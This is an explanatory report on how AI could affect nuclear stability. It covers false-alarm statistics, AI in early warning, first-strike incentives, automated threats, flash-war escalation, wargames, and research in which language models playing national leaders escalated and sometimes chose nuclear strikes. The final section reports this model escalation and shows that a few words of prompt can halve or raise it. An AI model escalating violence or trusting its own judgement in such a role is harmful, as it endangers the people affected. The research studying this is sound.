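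This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision and verification times largely from Wallace and colleagues, so errors in those times would make both estimates wrong.

The number of alarms left unresolved depends heavily on how long verification takes and how long leaders have to decide. The American records average 143 alarms a year, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. Barrett and colleagues' central value for average verification time is 3.5 minutes. Their central decision time for the United States under launch on warning is about 20 minutes against land-based missiles, and the formula leaves only 0.04 alarms out of the 12 unresolved. Against missiles from a nearby submarine, the decision time is 3.25 minutes, and between four and five alarms would remain unresolved if all 12 pointed to such missiles.

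In the full model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. False alarms are just as frequent, but officers have more time to resolve them.

History can test these estimates only loosely. Barrett and colleagues note that the 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, count against a risk above about 8% a year. But that record is consistent with both a 2% annual risk, which would give a 47% chance of 37 years without a war, and a 0.02% risk, which would give a chance above 99%.

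### Why most warnings are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are very rare. Suppose a warning system assesses 1,600 events a year, close to the number of conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted for 1979. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that the system recognises 99.9% of attacks and wrongly reports 0.1% of harmless events as attacks. It would produce 1.6 false alarms a year and a true one about once in 1,000 years, so only about one alarm in 1,600 would be true.

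Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *a* be the share of events that are attacks, *h* the share of attacks that the system recognises and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly reports. The probability that an alarm is true is

*P* = (*h* × *a*) / (*h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

In the example, *a* is one in 1.6 million. Even if a detector made a tenth as many false reports, about 160 of every 161 alarms would still be false.

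A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a satellite and a radar each have the accuracy above, both will mistake a harmless event for an attack only once in a million such events. A second report of an attack therefore raises the probability that it is real from 0.06% to about 38%. This is the statistical case for the American practice of waiting for a second kind of sensor. If the same fault can affect both sensors, the second report adds much less.

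### Why less evidence is enough in a crisis

The US warning system needed less sensor evidence to issue a high-confidence warning of attack during a crisis. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (information about whether an attack was likely). Signs of attack from any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence could already count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could supply the other. Because NORAD also worried about sabotage, it would treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

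One reason for this is statistical. In the same invented example, suppose leaders in a month-long crisis put the chance of attack at one in ten, and the system assesses 133 events that month. A report from one sensor then implies a 43% probability of a real attack, slightly more than two independent reports implied in normal times.

But this calculation depends on the leaders' estimate of the chance of attack, which may be wrong. If the true chance that month were one in 1,000, the probability of an attack after a single report would be 0.7%, but the leaders would believe it was 43%. Fear of an attack can therefore make a false alarm convincing without any change in the sensors. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, because both sides move forces and put more aircraft and ships near each other's sensors.

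Officers who don't expect an attack are more likely to doubt a warning of one, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that low tension made American officers sceptical from the start in November 1979. Soviet-American relations were much worse in 1983, but Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, still thought a sudden attack unlikely.

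### AI in early warning in 2026

AI had only a small role in American nuclear warning in 2026. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their nuclear example was cybersecurity for the command system.

Work on missile warning has continued. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate how likely it is to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections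 that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, and neither has a published error rate.

Agahi also says AI could help check a warning by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or by looking for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. In the model, filtering out false tracks lowers *r* and quicker checks shorten *m*, so quicker checks could bring the larger benefit.

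A filter could make matters worse if officers found its warnings harder to check. Suppose that software halves the number of alarms from four a year to two, but officers need an average of three minutes instead of two to work out why it raised each one. If they have ten minutes to decide, unresolved alarms would rise from 0.027 to 0.071 a year.

### Would AI have caught the past alarms?

AI would probably have helped most in June 1980, when the numbers on the displays jumped about and did not match the sensor data. Software can detect this kind of anomaly in seconds, even without machine learning. NORAD afterwards changed its test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and added automatic checks that outgoing messages had not been altered.

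In November 1979, simulated attack data appeared at several command posts at once. A filter that judged how realistic the attack looked might have made things worse, because the simulation was designed to look real. The matching displays were little evidence of an attack, since they all showed the same false data, and an AI system connected only to that data would have reported an attack too. The satellites and radars, which the simulation had not affected, showed that the alarm was false.

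The Soviet Union had a similar alarm in January 1978. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar site was showing the system to a visiting official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The screens showed an attack from China, and the army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

The alarms of 1983 and 1995 came from real objects or light that the system had not been prepared for. Forden suggests that 1983 may have been the first time since the satellites entered service that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in that way. If so, a learning system would have had no earlier example to train on. In 1995 the rocket resembled a Trident in speed and altitude, two of the features that Northrop's software uses, so software that relied on them might well have repeated the radar's mistake.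 Combining data from several sources could have helped, because the satellites showed no launches from American silos. Norway's notice could also have helped if someone had entered it into the system.

Developers cannot remove this weakness just by collecting more data. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so examples have to come from tests and simulations. Harmless events also keep changing as new rockets and satellites appear. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", and GAO later found that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs.

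AI is therefore most likely to reduce the danger when it speeds up checks on one sensor and still lets officers look at the raw data from another, instead of merging everything into a single assessment.

Better software could also weaken operators' distrust of warning systems, which has been a safeguard against false alarms. Podvig finds that Soviet operators knew their warning systems were unreliable and tended to treat strange signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about thirty missile force command centres, and only one obeyed it. If AI made false alarms rare, officers would have good reason to trust warnings more, but when a false alarm did occur, most of them would never have seen the system fail before.

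## Does AI speed give a reason to strike first?

The ability to attack quickly is not itself a reason to attack. A government that fears an attack has a reason to strike first only if it would suffer less by doing so than by letting its opponent strike first. AI could create such an advantage, mostly by making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. There is no public evidence that it has done so against a large nuclear power.

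### The burglar problem

Two governments that both prefer peace might still go to war because each fears the other will attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players. The version in Schelling (1980), a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a homeowner who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and the homeowner may shoot because the burglar might think so.

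A standoff between two gunmen is dangerous because shooting first gives an advantage. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by being quicker. Schelling argues that second-strike forces give nuclear powers the same assurance.

### When striking first pays

Suppose that war would cost a country *A* if its opponent strikes first and *B* if the country itself does, with *A* greater than *B*, and that peace costs nothing. If *q* is the chance that the opponent will strike, waiting costs *qA* on average, while striking costs *B* for certain. Striking first is cheaper when

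*q* > *B*/*A*

If *A* is 100 and *B* is 80, a government would expect to gain by striking first only if it thought an attack was more than 80% likely. If *B* falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40%.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". He warned in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) that a low threshold could make an attack look rational even on the ambiguous signals that every warning system sometimes produces. In the earlier example of a month-long crisis, a report from a single sensor implied a 43% chance that an attack was real. A government with a threshold of 0.8 would wait, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would gain by firing. The model leaves out a leader's horror at starting a nuclear war and the option of waiting a few more minutes for better evidence, both of which favour holding back.

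The formula has no term for speed. Suppose both sides learn to plan an attack in an hour instead of a day, but each has submarines that the other cannot find. A first strike would bring the same retaliation as before, so *B* stays close to *A* and neither side gains by going first. But even a navy that took six months to find every enemy submarine would lower *B* drastically if it could then keep track of them.

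A country can also suffer harm when neither side launches a nuclear strike, for instance if it is losing a conventional war. If that harm is *C*, the threshold becomes (*B* − *C*)/(*A* − *C*). With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *C* = 20, it falls from 0.4 to 0.25. An army that used AI to win quickly could therefore make its opponent more willing to use nuclear weapons, even without threatening those weapons. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat might change less than expected.

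Some weapons lower the threshold for striking first on both sides. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. They would do great damage in an American first strike, but Soviet missiles could easily destroy them before they were launched. Both Moscow and Washington would therefore have more to lose by waiting. An AI targeting network could have the same effect if it made an attack much more effective but was easy to disable once the war had begun.

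### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling argued that fear of a surprise attack usually doesn't give rational players who know the risks a reason to strike first. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20%, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. Each can see that the other has no reason to attack either, so their fears don't escalate. If the chance is 80%, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back only 0.04, so both attack.

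The change comes all at once, when suspicion reaches 50%. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.8 and being surprised −0.8, the threshold would be 20%. As in the simpler model, a larger first-strike advantage lowers the level of suspicion needed to start a war.

Fear can grow by degrees when warning systems make mistakes. A government that feels in more danger may accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its opponent then has reason to do the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1% plus a fraction *k* of the other side's chance. The two settle at

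*p* = 1% / (1 − *k*)

Each side's chance is 2% if *k* is 0.5 and 10% if *k* is 0.9. As *k* approaches 1, the chance rises without settling at a low level. Software that adjusted alarm thresholds in minutes would not change *k*, but it would bring the two sides to the same point sooner and leave diplomats less time to step in.

### Could AI find the missiles and submarines?

SIPRI examined two military uses of AI outside nuclear weapons: decision support, and autonomy in conventional systems that could threaten nuclear forces. In the model, these autonomous systems could lower *B*, while decision support could raise a leader's estimate of *q*. SIPRI supports its argument with a few cases but does not measure either effect.

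Mobile missile launchers survive by moving and hiding. Drones could watch them for long periods, and software could combine the drone video with other intelligence almost in real time. But as Horowitz points out, the attacker still has to pass on each location and get a weapon there before the launcher leaves. Suppose that analysis takes 30 minutes, a missile takes 20 to arrive and the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. The launcher could be 33 kilometres away by the time the missile lands. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, it could still be 14 kilometres away. The area where it might be would shrink by more than four-fifths but would still be far too large for one warhead to cover. To hit it with one warhead, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and redirect the missile in flight.

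The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.5% for a force of 50 and about 35% for a force of ten. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 survived. The chances may not be independent, however, because a tracking system that works well might find almost every launcher, and a single trick that defeats it might hide almost all of them.

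This arithmetic fits SIPRI's judgement that states with large, varied arsenals will probably remain able to retaliate in the near term, while smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

Submarines are harder to find. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and the US Office of Naval Research has tried to build software that tracks submarines better than people can. But underwater drones carry little power and communicate poorly, and Horowitz doubts that they could follow submarines in real time. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

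AI could also help the side hiding its weapons. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed nuclear platforms able to stay at sea or in the air for months could make a small force harder to destroy, but humans would have less control over the weapons on board.

### Command networks and mass strikes

An attacker could also lower *B* by cutting leaders off from their weapons. SIPRI is particularly concerned about systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If an opponent disabled them with an AI-assisted cyberattack during a conventional war, the United States might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

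A cyber weapon can also tempt its owner to use it early, because it stops working once the opponent repairs the flaw it depends on. In wargames described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), many players who had such a weapon against an opponent's nuclear command chose to use it. A cautious leader might still hesitate, because nobody can fully test the weapon on the real network without revealing it.

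Speed does help create a first-strike advantage when an attacker wants to hit many targets at once. If the attacker can hit ten launchers an hour, the crews of the last ten in a force of 50 have about four hours to move or fire, but they have no time if all the strikes land together. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but staff had prepared many of those targets long in advance, which is impossible for a launcher that keeps moving. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

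The war in Ukraine offers closer evidence. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine placed more emphasis on attacks from the air and explicitly mentioned drones. The Ukrainian attacks show that conventional weapons can reach parts of a large nuclear force. They did not threaten Russia's overall ability to retaliate, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

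### When software estimates the enemy's intentions

Decision-support software could make striking first look attractive by overstating the chance that an opponent will attack. SIPRI contrasts predicting where a missile will land, which follows from physics, with predicting what a government intends. Software may predict a missile's path well but a government's intentions badly, and a clear display can make both predictions look equally reliable.

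The Soviet Union tried something similar without modern AI, using a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

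The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on how quickly a country can act on it. SIPRI considers the danger greater where missiles can launch within minutes than where warheads are in storage. It also suggests requiring several people to authorise nuclear use, so that one leader who trusts the software too much cannot decide alone.

### Alerts that answer each other

Raising the alert level can make an opponent think an attack is coming. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that American and Soviet forces watched each other so closely that one side's alert could trigger the other's, which the first side would then detect and respond to.

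Governments raise alert levels for many reasons, and an observer can easily mistake one for another. The Pentagon created its Defense Condition (DEFCON) scale in 1959. In May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed, the United States raised its readiness from level 4 to level 3. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* says officials feared a Soviet move and considered the step "prudent". In October 1969, President Nixon used a nuclear alert as a signal. Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* says he wanted Moscow and Hanoi to believe he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. On 11 September 2001, the military raised the level partly because it was the quickest way to secure American bases, the former missile officer Bruce Blair told Smithsonian Magazine.

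The alert of October 1973 came closer to the pattern that Bracken feared. Near the end of the Arab-Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to act alone to enforce a ceasefire, and American intelligence detected that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Early on 25 October the United States went to DEFCON 3 to discourage Moscow from joining the war. The Soviet leadership did not answer with a nuclear alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, later wrote that the American move puzzled Politburo members and that some wanted to mobilise, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond.

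Moscow's leaders could stop the escalation because they had time to meet and could choose not to respond. An automatic response would have removed that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing Sagan's *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), also write that leaders who put nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert make accidents more likely.

In the first-strike model, an alert can either increase or reduce the opponent's reason to strike. Suppose it raises the opponent's *q* from 0.05 to 0.2. If the alert also involves sending submarines to sea, where the opponent cannot destroy them, the opponent's threshold might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, giving it less reason to strike. If the alert instead involves loading bombs onto aircraft parked close together, it raises suspicion and leaves the force just as vulnerable. AI surveillance would be most useful if the opponent could use it to distinguish between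 these cases. It would be most dangerous if it showed only a sudden rise in activity.

### What leaders believe about AI

Leaders have to estimate *A*, *B* and *q*, so AI could affect a crisis through false beliefs. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first trust a new technology too much, then trust it too little, and eventually learn what it can do. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because leaders might take chances in a crisis if they wrongly believe that AI has found all of an opponent's launchers.

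The opponent's beliefs matter too. SIPRI notes that the danger grows if both the user of an AI system and its adversary think the system makes an attack more likely to succeed. A country that believes its launchers are no longer safe may fear a first strike even if its opponent's software cannot find them. Foreign general staffs can read what American officials tell Congress, including the claim that AI has cut targeting "from days into seconds".

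Horowitz nevertheless thinks that many warnings exaggerate how reckless militaries would be. Armed forces want their systems to work, and an attacker would know that much could go wrong in trying to destroy every launcher at once. But he suggests that countries less sure of their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also concedes that AI is too new in this field for even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability.

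### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer, so a leader might make the threat more believable by letting one make the decision. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

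Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept the final decision, and in the other, AI would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such an attack, and said whether they would support the attack.

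The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled. The results for the second and third experiments come from the 2025 version of the study.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
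| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 percentage points lower |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated one. The automated version stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later experiments because a real system might allow someone to override the computer.

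The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they did not think Russia was much more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With only 117 participants, the finding needs to be replicated. Making the threat explicit also had a clearer effect on its credibility than automating it. When Putin made only a vague threat, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%.

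All three experiments made the automated threat unusually easy to believe, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to find out what an opponent's software would do, or whether anyone had switched it on. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even this uncertainty could make a target more cautious.

Automation can serve defence as well as coercion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the Soviet Perimeter, or Dead Hand, system as fundamentally defensive. Once active, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union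 could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders, which in the model means keeping *B* high for the United States.

If such a system raised *B* from 40 to 80, the attacker's threshold would double from 0.4 to 0.8, strengthening deterrence. But a computer error could still start a war when neither side had any reason to strike. In the first experiment, members of the public rated accidental nuclear use as over 13 percentage points more likely under automation, while the politicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The automated system in the Estonia scenario would fire in response to warnings from early-warning sensors, and in 1983 Soviet sensors of that kind registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

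## Can automated systems on two sides escalate without anyone intending it?

Two automated systems could escalate a clash that neither government wants if each answers the other's moves with stronger ones before people can step in. There is no documented case of this between states. The evidence comes from a stock market crash, a few wargames, and simulations in which language models play national leaders. Most of it concerns how people and machines judge a crisis, with very little on how fast they act.

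### The flash war argument

In the survey about Estonia, a Russian machine waited for an attack that people in NATO would have ordered, whereas a "flash war" involves machines on both sides. The name comes from flash crashes, sudden falls in financial markets that trading software makes worse. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, wrote in an article republished by the think tank CNAS (2018) that stock exchanges can suspend a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that armed forces may have to speed up just to keep pace with their rivals.

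According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a force that lets machines act alone in ordinary combat can outpace one that keeps a person at every step, because machines react faster than people. Each side therefore has a reason to write rules under which its systems act alone. It can test its own rules thoroughly, but nobody can test both sides' rules together, because rivals keep them secret. Two systems can interact badly even when both work as designed, so Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, treats this danger separately from false alarms and deliberate deception.

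Here is an invented example, in which a northern and a southern country patrol the same strait.

| Time | Event | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A northern drone loses its satellite signal and drifts into southern airspace | None (a fault) |
| 02:00:20 | A southern battery points its tracking radar at the drone | Track every intruder |
| 02:00:25 | A northern frigate jams the radar | Jam any radar that could guide a missile |
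| 02:00:45 | Southern batteries along the coast switch to automatic fire | Treat jamming as the start of an attack |
| 02:01:30 | The frigate launches decoy drones | Draw fire away when several batteries are ready |
| 02:02:00 | The batteries fire at the decoys, and one missile flies on towards the frigate | Shoot at anything approaching the coast |
| 02:02:40 | The frigate destroys the missile and then the battery, killing its crew | Destroy any launcher that fires on the ship |
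| 02:10:00 | Duty officers on both sides reach their commanders | |

The first people die 160 seconds after the fault, more than seven minutes before a commander hears about it. The escalation is accidental because a fault started it, but officers chose all the rules deliberately, without foreseeing how those rules would interact with the other side's.

Parts of the sequence are realistic, as the American pilot's attack on a friendly Patriot radar in 2003 shows. The last step is the most doubtful, because automatic ship defences such as Phalanx fire at incoming weapons, while an attack on a launcher in another country normally needs an order from a person. If that order is required, the automated sequence ends with a destroyed missile and no deaths.

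Automation could also escalate a crisis without firing anything. In a fictional scenario from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018), China lets an AI system raise the readiness of its logistics, cyber and space systems on its own. A Vietnamese fishing boat then collides with and sinks a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons, and ten minutes later an American carrier group enters the area. Software that treated these coincidences as a pattern could put forces on alert before anyone had asked why the ship sank.

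A simple model shows what speed contributes. Suppose that each response is *g* times as strong as the move before it, that a response takes *τ* minutes, and that people need *H* minutes to step in. By then the clash has grown by a factor of

*G* = *g*^(*H*/*τ*)

If *g* is 1.2, *τ* is one minute and *H* is 15 minutes, the clash becomes about 15 times as intense. If a person must approve each response and that takes 15 minutes, it grows by only a fifth. But if *g* is 0.8 and the systems still respond every minute, the clash falls to under 4% of its original intensity in the same 15 minutes. Speed amplifies the rules' existing tendency to escalate or de-escalate, so a rule to respond slightly less strongly than the provocation would be safe at any speed, provided the software measured the provocation correctly. In the example, it mistook a lost drone for an intruder and decoys for an attack.

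### What stopped the crash of 6 May 2010?

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania estimates the temporary loss at about $1 trillion and draws a close parallel with military AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated the crash and found that at 14:32 an investment firm began selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the software sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

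An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in futures by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds at 14:45:28. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price recovered. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Defense One (2015) argues that a person in the decision process can serve as a "human circuit breaker", as Petrov supposedly did in 1983. The crash supports this only in part, because no person could have judged the trades of those 14 seconds one by one, and the pause that helped was automatic. But the pause gave traders and their software time to reassess the price.

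War has no full equivalent of the trading pause, which worked because all trading in the contract went through one exchange that could stop buyers and sellers together. Two hostile navies have no shared operator that could do this. If only one navy's software pauses, its ships may be defenceless while the other navy keeps firing. The exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, but no one can reverse a sinking.

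Physical limits do slow a war, however. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, but a frigate carries perhaps a few dozen missiles, and each one takes time to reach its target. Attacks on computer networks resemble trading more closely because they have no flight time and use no ammunition. The market was already down more than 4% that day, partly because of fears about Greek debt, before the software deepened the fall. Likewise, automated forces would probably be most dangerous in a crisis that people had already made tense.

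### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. The players represented China, the United States and American allies including Japan, all of which had large numbers of autonomous systems. One of RAND's main findings was that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

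A summary by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

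China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, on its AI's advice. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

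No move in this account clearly depended on machine speed. The clearer causes are that the Americans did not understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and that China seems to have regarded attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, although they provoked a lethal response. People who had found China's behaviour unacceptable decided to sink the submarine. This fits the definition of inadvertent escalation well but is a poor example of a flash war.

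RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. It judged the opposite arrangement, with machines deciding and people exposed, the most dangerous. In the wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but they lost the initiative to China. A government that saw this result might conclude that machines should make more of its decisions.

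One game is a weak basis for a forecast. Even if a repeat with similar players were a fair test, one escalation in one game is statistically compatible with an escalation rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The autonomous forces were hypothetical, so their speed and behaviour reflected what the designers and players imagined. The game is more useful for finding mechanisms that planners had overlooked, such as using a weapon's autonomy setting to signal resolve.

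### Does it matter what players know about the enemy's AI?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer to an experiment. In two games in 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security led Green State, which had to protect an ally from Purple State. Both states had second-strike forces. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had adopted AI, and the other knew only that Purple had some AI.

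The organisers had written Purple's moves in advance so that it would escalate no matter what the players did. In the second round, Purple's missiles killed about 20 of the ally's troops and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and air bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The knowledge made little measurable difference. Both groups combined diplomatic, economic and military pressure in the first round. They did not differ significantly in the average severity of their choices, their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation, or which part of Purple's military network they chose to attack.

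In the third round, the players who did not know Purple's AI level chose significantly harsher conventional strikes, hoping that a show of force would compensate for their uncertainty and end the crisis. Players who did know preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Some of them also wanted to disrupt the software that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down. Some players who did not know Purple's AI level, however, feared that cutting its communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information.

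CSIS suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI may itself cause inadvertent escalation. That is plausible, but the study made at least six comparisons between the groups and found only one significant difference. If six independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The null results are also weak evidence, because with about 15 players in a group, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

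CSIS acknowledges that it needed more players, more of them from outside the United States, and a comparison game against a rival without AI. Because both groups faced a rival with AI, the games cannot show whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous. They also could not produce a flash war, because Purple followed a script and the players had time to talk.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models make the decisions for eight imaginary nations. Each simulated game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and one model played all eight nations. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another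 model described the consequences.

All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

They had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts in 48 teams with three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams, by giving them all the same crisis. In the crisis, Chinese militia boats approach an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the players decide how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties on the boats, and the players must plan a response.

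GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled people less. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Simulated teams of pacifists behaved much like simulated teams of "aggressive sociopaths", which is a serious weakness if military staff want to use a model to predict a particular opponent.

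The experts' own choices changed with the opponent's conduct but did not measurably depend on how accurate the AI weapon was or how well its crew had been trained. Like the CSIS games, this suggests that technical information about AI has less influence in a crisis than what the opponent does.

Users can make a model escalate less with simple changes. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten games per setting and scored the severity of each nation's actions.

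| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less random output (temperature 0.5 instead of 1.0) | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any change, each nation averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about two actions every three games across all eight nations. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly.

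Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. Their result also shows that a model's restraint can be fragile. If adding fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, adding other words could presumably increase it. The scoring ignored whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that surrendered everything would have scored well.

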